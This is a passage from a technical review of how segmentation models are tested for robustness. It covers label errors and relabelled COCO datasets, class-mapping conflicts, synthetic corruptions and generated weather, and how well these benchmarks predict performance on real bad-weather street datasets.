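A simpler approach is to rank whole images. Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, take the probability s that a network gives to the annotated class at each pixel. A plain average of these values hides small errors, while the minimum depends on a single pixel. Their score, softmin, is an average that weights each pixel in proportion to exp((1 − s)/0.1), so pixels with low s count most. If s is 0.05 in a mislabelled patch covering 1% of an image and 0.95 elsewhere, the patch lowers the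 plain average from 0.95 to 0.94 but lowers softmin to 0.06.

On rendered street scenes with planted errors, softmin was particularly effective at finding images with missing objects, swapped classes or badly drawn outlines. In *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking* (Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026), two more elaborate methods, which compare the labels with the predictions of several networks, outperformed softmin at ranking satellite images by the amount of planted error.

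### Learning from planted errors

In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) train a network to find label errors. They alter the labels of about a fifth of the objects in a dataset by deleting a label, changing its class or adding one for an object that isn't there. The detector receives the image, the altered labels, another network's prediction and a map of where the labels and prediction disagree. It learns to outline the planted errors and can then search the original labels for real ones.

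The detector found 96% of the errors planted in Cityscapes, compared with 33% for Rottmann and Reese's method. It found 82% in ADE20K, 85% in PASCAL VOC and 76% in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. The comparison with the older method gives the detector an advantage, because it was trained on errors planted by the same procedure as the test errors, and a third of the planted errors were invented objects, which the older method can't detect.

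The advantage is much smaller on real errors. Penquitt and colleagues manually reviewed suggestions from both methods and confirmed 459 errors in the Cityscapes validation labels. The new detector found 70% of these and the older method found 60%. Both percentages are probably too high, since the list contains only errors that at least one method suggested. The new detector also made 4,568 false suggestions, so a reviewer would have to check about 15 suggestions for each real error found.

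The team released corrected labels, but its experiments evaluate error detectors, so they don't show whether the corrections would change the scores or ranking of segmentation models. By a rough calculation, if all 459 errors were overlooked bicycles of 1,000 pixels each, and bicycles covered the same share of pixels as in the training set, a perfect model would score about 90% on bicycles and 99.5% overall. If the overlooked bicycles averaged 5,000 pixels, it would score 98.2% overall. Errors on this scale could matter when two models are a point apart, but they can't explain a 20-point drop in bad weather.

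### Redrawn masks and changed rankings

The best evidence on rescoring comes from COCO, where models outline each object separately. A predicted outline, or mask, counts as correct if its overlap with a reference mask, measured as intersection over union (IoU), reaches a threshold. The score, average precision (AP), is averaged over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so it rewards precise outlines.

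In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) corrected COCO's validation labels and called the result COCO-ReM. The original annotators had drawn straight-edged polygons without holes, so the mask of a cup included the gap inside its handle. Singh and colleagues refined the outlines with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, then added overlooked objects and removed duplicates. They inspected every refined outline and redid about 900 poor ones.

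Singh and colleagues rescored fifty published models, all trained on the original labels, and every one scored higher. For four strong models, refining the outlines alone raised the average AP from 49.6 to 57.3. The later corrections lowered it to 55.5, perhaps because the models had trouble with the added objects. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of objects, since AP tends to be higher on smaller test sets.

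The ranking changed too. Query-based models, which turn a set of learned vectors into masks, gained more than region-based models, which draw a box around an object and then fill in a mask. On the original labels, a region-based model with a ConvNeXt-XL network led the query-based Mask2Former with a Swin-B network by 47.7 to 46.4. On COCO-ReM, Mask2Former led by 52.2 to 51.8. The reversal comes from the stricter thresholds. At the loosest threshold, where a rough outline is enough, the region-based model still led by 70.7 to 69.7.

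It is unclear how much of this reversal is a correction. SAM drew most of the new outlines, so the labels may favour models whose outlines resemble SAM's. However, Singh and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people preferred SAM's masks to those of ViTDet, a region-based model, even though ViTDet scored higher on the original COCO labels. The old labels therefore probably penalized sharp outlines, but the new ones may exaggerate the difference.

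Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, present another version, Sama-COCO, for which a team of up to 500 annotators revised the labels of all 123,287 images. They trained the same network on each set of labels and tested it on both. Its mask AP was highest when the training and test labels came from the same team:

| Training labels | Tested on original COCO labels | Tested on Sama-COCO labels |
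|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 37.2 | 36.5 |
| Sama-COCO | 34.9 | 38.9 |

Both columns use the same images, so this is concept shift. Training on the other team's labels lowers the score by about 2.4 points. Readers of a robustness paper could easily mistake a drop of that size for a failure to handle new images.

Scores also moved in opposite directions on the two corrected versions of COCO. The network Singh and colleagues tested rose from 37.1 on the original labels to 39.1 on COCO-ReM, while Zimmermann and colleagues' network, which had nearly the same design, fell from 37.2 to 36.5 on Sama-COCO. Both teams wanted more precise outlines, but they made different decisions about crowds, small objects and objects that partly hide one another.

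Zimmermann and colleagues compared the original COCO labels with the Sama-COCO labels by scoring one set as predictions against the other. The mask AP was 41 to 42, although the Sama-COCO annotators had started from the original labels. Several networks in Singh and colleagues' comparison score above 47 on the original labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because AP ranks predictions by confidence and human labels have no confidence scores. Still, it suggests that the best networks have learned COCO's annotation habits as well as its objects.

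Better training labels can help even when another team labelled the test set. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) reports that training on its refined COCO labels raised one detector's AP on Sama-COCO from 34.3 to 35.4. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only one network design, so their experiment provides no evidence about model rankings. Rottmann and Reese cite Northcutt and colleagues' finding that label errors in the test sets of ImageNet and several other datasets make benchmark comparisons unstable.

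### When datasets define classes differently

A label can be correct in one dataset and wrong in another. Cityscapes has separate classes for "person" and "rider", while COCO uses "person" for both. A model trained on COCO will label a cyclist "person", which counts as an error for both classes under the Cityscapes rules.

Suppose a test set contains 8,000 pixels of pedestrians and 2,000 of riders, and the model labels all 10,000 as "person". Its IoU is 80% for "person" and zero for "rider". These two scores lower the mIoU over the 19 Cityscapes classes by 6.3 points, although the model detected every human pixel. If the class mapping merges the two classes in both the labels and the predictions, this loss disappears.

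In *MSeg*, Lambert, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such conflicts from seven datasets, including Cityscapes, COCO and driving datasets from India and the United States. They combined the class lists and merged synonyms, which left 316 classes, and then reduced these to 194. When one dataset's class covered several of another's, they split it if annotators could sort the existing masks into the narrower classes without drawing new boundaries, and otherwise kept the broader class. For example, they split COCO's "person" masks into pedestrians, bicyclists, motorcyclists and other riders.

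Some classes overlap without either containing the other. In Cityscapes, "terrain" means grass, soil or sand that isn't meant for driving. The Indian dataset's "non-drivable fallback" class partly overlaps with it. Lambert and colleagues left such masks unlabelled, but they still split 31 classes and relabelled 221,323 masks, which took more than 1.34 years of annotators' time. *Automatic universal taxonomies for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) points out that MSeg omits 61 classes to limit this work, and that adding a new class would mean relabelling all seven datasets.

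To measure the benefit, Lambert and colleagues trained the same network on three versions of the combined data and tested it on datasets it had never seen. The scores are mIoU:

| Version of the training data | CamVid | KITTI | WildDash | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes combined by name only | 56.3 | 61.6 | 55.9 | 17.8 |
| Common class list | 82.0 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 70.2 |
| Common class list and relabelled masks | 83.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 | 70.7 |

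On the street-scene datasets CamVid, KITTI and WildDash, the common class list accounts for most of the improvement. Relabelling adds about a point on CamVid and KITTI and nothing on WildDash, which has only 70 labelled images. But the first row also uses a cruder mapping at test time, which gives the model credit for a class only if the two lists use the same name for it. The 26-point jump on CamVid therefore combines better training with fairer scoring, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

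A 2020 contest shows how scoring alone can change a ranking. On the street dataset Mapillary Vistas, the MSeg model scored 34.2 and the contest winner, SwiftNet, scored 40.4. MSeg's class list merges 19 of the 65 Mapillary classes into broader ones, for instance by counting potholes and lane markings as road, so the model scored zero on all 19. When Lambert and colleagues rescored the same predictions without those classes, MSeg led 48.3 to 43.5. The original score is still the right one for a user who needs to locate lane markings, but it is a poor measure of how well the model performs on unfamiliar images.

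The MSeg model also trailed SwiftNet by 7.6 points on WildDash-v2, a dataset of unusual and hazardous road scenes that SwiftNet had trained on and MSeg had not. Part of the gap comes from the label mapping rather than weak robustness, because WildDash-v2 scores vans and lane markings as separate classes, while MSeg counts vans as cars and lane markings as road.

A mapping can also make a model look more robust than it is, because confusing two merged classes no longer counts as an error. In the Cityscapes paper, Cordts and colleagues report that FCN-8s, an early network, scores 65.3% on the 19 classes but 85.7% when they group the classes into broad categories such as "vehicle" and "human". If a researcher used the 19 classes for the in-domain score and a coarser list for the shifted score, a large drop in performance could disappear, so both scores need the same class list.

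### Do shared errors cancel?

Every model on a benchmark is scored against the same labels, so label errors may leave comparisons between models intact, provided that each error lowers every model's score by about the same amount. There is some evidence that rankings hold up, since nine network designs kept their ImageNet ranking on ImageNot, whose labels nobody had checked.

The COCO masks violate that assumption. Their rough outlines lower the scores of query-based models more than those of region-based models, enough to reverse the ranking of models whose scores differ by about a point. A similar problem could arise in street scenes if annotators drew poles too thick or filled the gaps in fences, because a network that preserved fine detail would then score lower than one that blurred it.

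Label errors also don't cancel out when one test set has more of them than the other. Suppose annotators leave out 5% of bicycle pixels in daylight and 20% at night, when they can't see the wheels clearly. A perfect model would score 95% by day and 80% by night, a drop of 15 points. The errors might lower every model's scores about equally, so the ranking could stay the same, but the labels would still be the cause of the drop.

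Label error rates seem to differ between datasets. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) applied the same automatic method and cutoff to two datasets and flagged 2.8% of COCO's annotations for review, compared with 0.4% in a driving dataset from Waymo. These are suspected errors, not confirmed ones, and the figures don't compare good weather with bad. Annotators for ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, were shown a clear picture of the same place to limit errors caused by poor visibility. To estimate how much of a reported drop in performance could come from the labels, two people could label a few dozen images from both the clean and the shifted test set, and their agreement could be compared class by class.

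## Altering the images: artificial corruptions, simulators and generated weather

Labelling a second set of images is slow, and the new labels may contain more errors than the old ones. Researchers can avoid both problems by altering images that already have labels. If they add noise to a Cityscapes photograph, the cars and pavements stay where they were, so the old labels should still fit. The streets, camera and annotators also stay the same, so only the noise can have caused a drop in the score. Such a test can't show by itself whether a model that performs well on artificial snow will also perform well on real snow.

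### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Most corruption benchmarks use the set that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created for ImageNet in 2019. Its 15 corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitations of weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four other changes (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes in five severities, so applying the full set to the 500 Cityscapes validation images yields 37,500 test images.

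Those 37,500 images still show only 500 scenes. In *GramLoop*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 images from ADE20K to test a method that repeats part of a network's computation. The method raised the average score over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity by 0.053 points, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.082. They computed the interval by resampling the 15 corruptions, so it accounts for variation across corruptions but not across scenes. On four sets of 500 unaltered images, the method's effect ranged from −0.14 to +0.35 points.

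The network in that experiment, DINOv3, has seven billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion images. It scores 62.6 on the clean ADE20K images and averages 56.6 on the corrupted ones. Large models' scores now drop only slightly under some corruptions, such as fog (61.4), but drop more under others.

### The first large study of segmentation models

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, made almost 400,000 test images from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. They thought the standard corruptions were unrealistic and added some of their own, for a total of 19. One of their additions imitates the blur of real lenses, which grows toward the edge of the picture. Another imitates camera noise, which is stronger in dark areas.

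They trained every model on clean images only. These are some of their Cityscapes results, averaged over severities:

| Model | Clean | Fog | Snow | Gaussian noise | Camera-like noise | Defocus blur | Lens blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ with MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 47.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 |
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 55.1 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 39.9 | 56.3 | 75.2 |
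| DeepLabV3+ with Xception-71 | 78.6 | 64.1 | 18.8 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 76.4 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 34.4 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 53.2 | 76.9 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 67.9 | 12.4 | 5.5 | 29.7 | 58.4 | 80.3 |

Among the DeepLabV3+ models, those that score higher on clean images mostly also score higher on corrupted ones. The other designs follow this pattern less closely. For example, PSPNet and the Xception-71 model differ by 0.2 points on clean images but by 30 points on images with artificial fog.

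Kamann and Rother summarize robustness in two ways. Let D be 1 − mIoU. Corruption degradation (CD) divides a model's D by that of a reference model, after summing each over severities. The relative version (rCD) first subtracts each model's D on clean images:

CD = Σ D / Σ D(ref)

rCD = Σ (D − D_clean) / Σ (D(ref) − D_clean(ref))

CD and rCD can give opposite results. With MobileNet-V2 as the reference, Xception-71 seems more robust to snow by CD (81.2/86.3, or 94%) but less robust by rCD (59.8/58.3, or 103%), because its performance fell slightly further from a higher starting point. Over all corruptions, both measures usually improved with clean performance within the DeepLabV3+ family. For the other designs, CD improved but rCD got slightly worse. So the finding that better models are more robust holds more widely for absolute scores than for drops in performance.

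One of their experiments shows that choosing a design by its clean score can make a model less robust to corruption. They replaced a module of the Xception-71 model with one that an automated search had found by maximizing performance on clean images. The clean score rose from 78.6 to 78.8, while the score under impulse noise fell from 10.8 to 2.8 and the score in snow from 18.8 to 14.4.

### What goes into the average

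The five severity levels have no physical unit. Severity 3 snow doesn't correspond to any measured snowfall, so a larger drop in snow than in fog may only mean that the designers made the snow stronger. The Xception-71 model scores 45 points lower in artificial snow than in artificial fog. For real weather, *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a Cityscapes-trained HRNet at 58.7 in fog and 44.2 in snow, a gap of 14.5 points. The networks differ, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between the two gaps.

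How designers imitate an image fault also affects a model's score. Lens blur lowered the Xception-71 model's score by 2 points, and the standard defocus blur lowered it by 18. Camera-like noise lowered it by 28 points and Gaussian noise by 64, even though Kamann and Rother left out the two strongest levels of noise because the models did so badly on them. Nobody matched the amounts of blur or noise, so these gaps reflect differences in strength as well as realism.

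An average gives each corruption equal weight, and seven of the standard 15 are noise or blur. A training method that adds 15 points on the three kinds of noise and nothing on the other twelve corruptions would raise the average by 3 points, and a reader could mistake that for a general gain in robustness.

Reporting the worst case instead makes the result depend on the hardest corruption in the set. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) reports worst-case scores for 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. The detectors failed almost completely on the tests with motion blur and fog that account for scene depth. Their worst-case scores were too low to show much about how robustness to corruption relates to other kinds of robustness.

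Some corruptions also shift objects within the image. Zoom blur blends a picture with enlarged copies of itself, which smears objects outward from the centre, but the corrupted version of ADE20K keeps the original labels. Chen and colleagues' DINOv3 model scores 42.4 under zoom blur, ten points below its next-worst result, and part of that gap may be label error. Kamann and Rother avoided this problem in their test of lens distortion by distorting the labels along with the image.

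### Do the scores predict real bad weather?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took models trained on Cityscapes and scored them on two kinds of test data. One was the Cityscapes validation set with the 15 corruptions at severity 3, chosen because earlier researchers had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The other was ACDC, the dataset of real streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then computed the correlation across models, where 1 would mean that the artificial scores predict the real ones perfectly along a straight line:

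| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to "go into the wild" to collect such images. The figures for single conditions don't support this. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation between models that one score accounts for, and it is 75% for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for night. The low figure for night is unsurprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Artificial frost, which lays a photograph of frost over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, but someone who had only the artificial tests could not have known to use it. Agnihotri and colleagues also warn that the corruptions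 are not reliable for every condition.

Even a perfect correlation would only show that the artificial test ranks the models correctly and preserves the relative gaps between them. Every model could still score 30 points lower in artificial snow than in real snow. A developer who wants to know whether a car can drive safely in snow needs the score from real snow.

### Are good models simply good at everything?

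The overall correlation of 0.759 may arise simply because some models are better at segmentation in general and score higher on any test. If general quality correlated at 0.87 with both the artificial and the real scores, and nothing else connected those scores, they would correlate with each other at 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* does find that models that score better on clean images tend to score better on corrupted ones.

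To check for this, one can ask whether the artificial test predicts real scores better than the clean Cityscapes score does. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report that comparison. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* does, for 40 models trained only on Cityscapes. It gives these correlations with scores in real fog:

| Test images | Correlation with real fog scores |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes with the standard fog corruption | 0.70 |
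| Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 0.77 |
| Cityscapes, unaltered | 0.78 |
| Cityscapes with physically simulated fog | 0.82 |
| Images from SDXL, a larger generator | 0.89 |

The standard fog corruption predicted performance in real fog no better than the unaltered images did. Its correlation was 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.83 for 40 models. This doesn't prove that it predicts worse, but the artificial fog shows no sign of adding information. The correlation is also twice the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for fog, but the two teams tested different models, and correlations depend heavily on how much the models in a collection vary.

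Scores on generated night images, however, correlate at 0.85 with scores on real ones. This is more than twice the correlation for clean Cityscapes scores, which must therefore be below 0.43. General quality, at least as the clean score measures it, can't explain the 0.85 because it predicts night performance too poorly. Generated snow also predicted real performance much better than the clean score did. The high correlation for the standard snow corruption may therefore also reflect more than general quality, but neither team compared it with the clean score on the same models.

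### Which corruptions make a good proxy

Research on classification had already cast doubt on artificial tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that robustness to artificial shifts transfers little or not at all to natural ones. Raw scores on the two kinds of shift can still be highly correlated, because the paper measured effective robustness, the part of a shifted score above what the in-domain score predicts. This measure excludes general model quality, which raw scores include.

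Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, are more optimistic. They argue that the result depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes, and they start by measuring how much two corruptions overlap. They train one model on images with the first corruption, another on images with the second, and a third on clean images. Suppose the clean-trained model keeps 40% of its accuracy under either corruption, and training on one corruption raises this to 80% for that corruption and 70% for the other. Each corruption-trained model then gets three quarters of the gain that training on the other corruption would give, so the overlap is 0.75.

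Laugros and colleagues computed this for every pair among 40 corruptions and sorted the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and movements of the image. They also measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between these losses was 0.67 for pairs of corruptions within a group and 0.10 for pairs from different groups.

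Next they assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and compared them with five real shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set. With six corruptions from only two groups, the average correlation with the losses under the real shifts was 0.668. With one corruption from each of the six groups, it was 0.716, and with three from each it was 0.748. For benchmarks of 12 corruptions, the correlation was lower when some groups had many more members than others, falling from 0.740 to 0.680 in the most uneven case.

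Two widely used sets of ImageNet corruptions averaged 0.70 and 0.65, so a better selection helps only modestly. On the rebuilt test set, which resembles ordinary ImageNet, the older sets predicted losses better than the new selections did (0.86 and 0.92 against 0.79). The new selections had their clearest advantage on the renditions, which look very different from ordinary ImageNet, so no selection was the best proxy for every shift. Laugros and colleagues worked only on classification and say their method still needs testing on tasks such as segmentation.

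### Training on something close to the test

Developers often alter training images at random, a technique called augmentation. If the alterations resemble the test corruptions, the model's score on corrupted images rises whether or not it would do better in real weather. Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie showed this on ImageNet in 2021. They measured how similar augmentations and corruptions are and found that greater similarity went with better scores. They also found that existing augmentation methods did significantly worse on new corruptions unlike the standard ones.

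For segmentation, Yin and colleagues report what happens in real weather after a network trains on Cityscapes images with added blur, fog and impulse noise:

| Network and training | Cityscapes | Rain | Fog | Snow | Night | ACDC average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, ordinary | 70.5 | 44.2 | 58.7 | 44.2 | 18.9 | 41.5 |
| HRNet, with corruptions | 69.3 | 50.8 | 60.8 | 38.3 | 22.8 | 43.2 |
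| SegFormer, ordinary | 67.9 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 47.0 |
| SegFormer, with corruptions | 67.4 | 54.0 | 64.7 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 49.2 |

So some of the improvement transfers to real conditions. Both networks gained in rain and fog, though HRNet lost six points in snow. The average gains of about two points are small compared with those from training on labelled ACDC images, which brings HRNet to 65.9 and SegFormer to 63.6. A large improvement on a corruption benchmark would be poor evidence of a comparable improvement on the road, particularly if the training included similar corruptions. Readers could judge this more easily if papers listed their training augmentations next to the corruptions they test on.

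### Simulated and generated streets

Noise and blur change an image's pixels without regard to what the image shows. A driving simulator can instead re-render a street scene in different weather, with exact labels, because the program tracks which object produced each pixel. SHIFT (2022), a synthetic driving dataset, varies the conditions in its street scenes both in discrete steps and continuously, which lets researchers see how performance changes as conditions get worse.

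Rendered streets don't look like photographs, so if a model trained on Cityscapes photographs does badly in SHIFT's fog, the computer graphics may be as much the cause as the fog. Comparing rendered fog with rendered clear weather removes most of this problem, but the model may still react differently to real fog.

Image generators are a newer option. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* trains an add-on to Stable Diffusion that turns a Cityscapes label map into a matching street photograph. It then generates images from validation-set label maps and captions ending in phrases such as "in snow". The existing label maps serve as labels for the new images, and the method uses no real photographs of bad weather. About 500 generated images were enough for stable results. Scores on these images correlated with scores on real photographs at 0.85 for night and snow, 0.86 for rain and 0.71 for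 Indian streets. With SDXL, the correlation for Indian streets rose to 0.93.

The correlations are weaker for individual classes. In fog they range from 0.83 for trucks to 0.21 for fences and 0.03 for walls. For bicycles in India the correlation is −0.16, perhaps because few bicycles appear in those images. Generated images are therefore better for comparing models overall than for finding out which objects a model will miss. The paper recommends using them to discard weak models before testing on real data. The evidence for this use is stronger than Agnihotri and colleagues' evidence for doing without real images.

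### Does it matter whether the images look real?

A common measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). One passes the artificial and the real images through a trained network, and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features for each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Yin and colleagues measured how far three sets of images were from ACDC, where a distance of zero means identical distributions. The distances were 242 to 274 for SHIFT, 155 to 182 for the images from *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, and 137 to 187 for their own images, which they made by editing Cityscapes photographs. Their night images were worse than those of an older method, and they suspect that current generators handle brightness badly.

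FID reflects differences in streets and cameras as well as weather. Unaltered Cityscapes images have a distance of 185 from ACDC's fog images, and adding the standard fog corruption increases it to 191. The distance is also an unreliable guide to whether a test is useful. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, an older generator's night images were further from real night images than unaltered daytime Cityscapes images were (254 against 237), yet scores on them correlated with real night scores at 0.83, almost as well as the best alternative. When real images of a condition exist, it makes more sense to check whether scores on artificial images predict scores on the real ones than whether the artificial images look right.

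### When the labels no longer fit

All these tests assume that the label map still describes the altered image, an assumption that is less likely to hold the more freely a program changes the image. Yin and colleagues show examples in which the generator used by *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* changed the layout of the street, so a model that correctly labels the new layout loses points. They also describe edits that change more than intended, such as an edit meant to recolour an object that also alters its surroundings.

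Labels are harder to define for weather, because snow may hide the kerb and it is debatable whether the snow-covered pixels should still count as pavement. ACDC's annotators could consult clear-weather images of the same scenes, so its labels often describe what lies under the snow. Generated images that reuse a clear-weather label map are labelled the same way, but ACDC also marks ambiguous regions and the generated sets don't.

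Yin and colleagues limit drift by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited object. They also run a segmentation network trained on real photographs over the edited image and exclude any pixel where the network's error is more than twice or less than half its average for that class. People then review the images and keep the best ones. The pixel filter removes many faulty regions, but a large error can also mean that the edit has exposed a real weakness, so the filter may hide some failures, especially those that the tested models share with the filtering network.

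As a useful control, they also scored models on images that the generator had reconstructed without edits, because reconstruction alone changes an image slightly. It lowered scores by 1.2 points on PASCAL VOC images and 0.7 on COCO-Stuff images, much less than most of the edits did.

### Changing an object instead of the weather

Street benchmarks mostly vary the weather, but the objects in them vary too. Yin and colleagues edited photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO-Stuff to give objects another colour or material, and changed the weather or artistic style of whole images. They tested 13 models, and the average mIoU was:

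| Change | PASCAL VOC images | COCO-Stuff images |
|---|---|---|
| None (reconstructed) | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| Colour | 80.5 | 41.9 |
| Material | 60.0 | 39.2 |
| Weather | 79.6 | 37.5 |
| Style | 76.2 | 35.6 |

Changing an object's material did the most damage on the PASCAL VOC images, where the average fell by 23 points, but on the COCO-Stuff images both weather and style did more. The paper's conclusion that models are more vulnerable to changes of material than to any other change of appearance therefore holds only for PASCAL VOC. Material hurt more than colour on both sets of images, which fits earlier evidence that networks rely on surface texture. Some of the loss may again come from the labels, since a dog made of stone is a statue and it isn't obvious that a model should call it a dog.

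Training with corruptions raised Mask2Former's score from 85.3 to 86.2 on the weather edits of PASCAL VOC images but lowered it from 61.5 to 55.6 on the material edits. A benchmark with only the weather edits would have shown an improvement.

Yin and colleagues also shrank objects or moved them within the picture, and scored the models only on the object itself. These changes lowered scores much less than changes in appearance did, and the newest models had no clear advantage. When the appearance of PASCAL VOC images changed, older convolutional networks kept 81% to 86% of their score, while the newer models, which accept any class name as text and have trained on far more data, kept 90% to 94%. When size and position changed, both groups kept about 95%.

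On COCO-Stuff images, SEEM, one of the newer models, kept 90% of its score under these changes, while the much older DeepLabV3+ kept 94%. DeepLabV3+ is more robust by that ratio, but SEEM still scored higher when objects moved furthest (24.9 versus 20.8).

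## Tests on separately collected datasets and the distance between them

Testing a Cityscapes-trained model on another team's photographs can measure how well it handles real bad weather rather than simulated bad weather. But the other team drove in different places, used a different camera and followed its own labelling rules, so a lower score could come from any of these differences as well as from the weather.

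### How the usual target datasets were made

Mapillary runs a service where people share street-level photographs. In *The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes*, Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues (2017) describe how they chose 25,000 images from a pool of about 140 million. They wanted a range of countries, seasons and cameras, from phones to professional rigs, and preferred images with many objects. They rejected images with strong motion blur or major windscreen reflections. They chose some of the images by running a trained segmentation model on new photographs and looking for the ones it segmented worst. According to Mapillary's *Upgrading to Vistas 2.0* (2021), the company later relabelled the dataset with almost twice as many classes, so two scores reported on "Vistas" may be based on different sets of labels.

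For *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues deliberately collected the kind of image that Mapillary threw out. They started from a checklist of more than 1,000 things that can disrupt computer vision, kept those relevant to street scenes and grouped them into ten hazards, including blur, overexposure and windscreen reflections. Then they searched dashcam videos on YouTube for examples from around the world. The hidden test set also has 15 images on which a model ought to report low confidence, such as an aquarium and an upside-down street. The dataset is tiny, but *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) presents a successor with more than 5,000 scenes.

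Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, gathered 100,000 dashcam videos from drivers in the United States and labelled every pixel of one frame from each of 10,000 videos. Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *IDD*, took frames from 182 drives in and around two Indian cities, sampling more densely at junctions and in crowds. Their annotators practised on Cityscapes images until they matched the original labels with more than 95% accuracy. IDD's class list still differs from that of Cityscapes, because Indian streets needed classes such as auto-rickshaw and separate labels for the ground beside the road, some of which is drivable. Varma and colleagues kept all frames from a drive in the same set but did not divide the sets by location, so training and test images may show the same streets.

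*ACDC* (2021) pairs images of Swiss roads in fog, rain and snow and at night with images of the same scenes in clear conditions. Annotators first labelled what they could make out in the adverse-condition image alone, then used the clear one to fill in the rest. The dataset marks the regions whose content was uncertain.

| Dataset | Year | Where | Images with pixel labels | Training / validation / test |
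|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapillary Vistas | 2017 | Every continent except Antarctica | 25,000 | 18,000 / 2,000 / 5,000 |
| BDD100K | 2018 | United States | 10,000 | 7,000 / 1,000 / 2,000 |
| IDD | 2018 | Bangalore and Hyderabad | 10,004 | about 70% / 10% / 20% |
| WildDash | 2018 | Worldwide | 226 | 0 / 70 / 156 |
| ACDC | 2021 | Switzerland | 4,006, plus 1,503 clear ones | 1,600 / 406 / 2,000 (bad conditions only) |

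The part of a dataset that researchers use may be less varied than the dataset's reputation suggests. Yu and colleagues report that BDD100K has about as many night-time as daytime videos, and that they chose the 10,000 clips for pixel labelling at random. That should give thousands of labelled night images. But the *ACDC* team looked through all 10,000 and found only 1,346 with night, fog, rain or snow. Either the sample was not random with respect to light, or the two teams defined night very differently.

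### One score, several causes

Varma and colleagues trained the same network on Cityscapes and on IDD and tested each version on both, using 16 classes that the datasets share:

| Training data | mIoU on Cityscapes | mIoU on IDD |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 76 | 34 |
| IDD | 49 | 70 |

The Cityscapes model scores 42 points lower on IDD's Indian images than on Cityscapes. A network of the same design trained on IDD scores 70 on those Indian images, 36 points more than the Cityscapes model. The other 6 points of the drop are a rough measure of how much harder IDD is. The measure is rough because the IDD model also had more than twice as many training images. On Cityscapes, the IDD model scores 27 points below the Cityscapes model.

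Scores for single classes hint at the causes. On pavement, the Cityscapes model scores 22 in India and the IDD model scores 26 in Germany, though they score 84 and 68 on their own datasets. Both models would fail this way if the two teams drew the edge of the road by different rules. On people, the IDD model scores 74 on Cityscapes, close to the Cityscapes model's 81, while the Cityscapes model scores only 30 on IDD. A difference in rules should hurt both models, so the more likely cause is that Cityscapes shows too narrow a range of people and settings.

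A cross-dataset score can also partly reflect a mistake. Varma and colleagues report that a network trained on BDD100K scores 32 on IDD, with exactly zero on pavement, walls, fences, traffic signs and traffic lights. The same network scores between 25 and 62 on these classes when tested on BDD100K. The five zeros look more like the result of a faulty class mapping than five separate recognition failures, although the paper does not explain them. Without those classes, the average would be 46.

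Published scores can disagree even when the source dataset, target dataset and network design are the same. The *ACDC* team reports a score of 38.4 in fog for an HRNet trained on Cityscapes, while Yin and colleagues, in their work on edited images, list 58.7. This 20-point gap is larger than most improvements that robustness papers report, but the two sources' scores for rain are within a point of each other. The networks may have had different training recipes, or the teams may have used different parts of ACDC.

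### Changing less at a time

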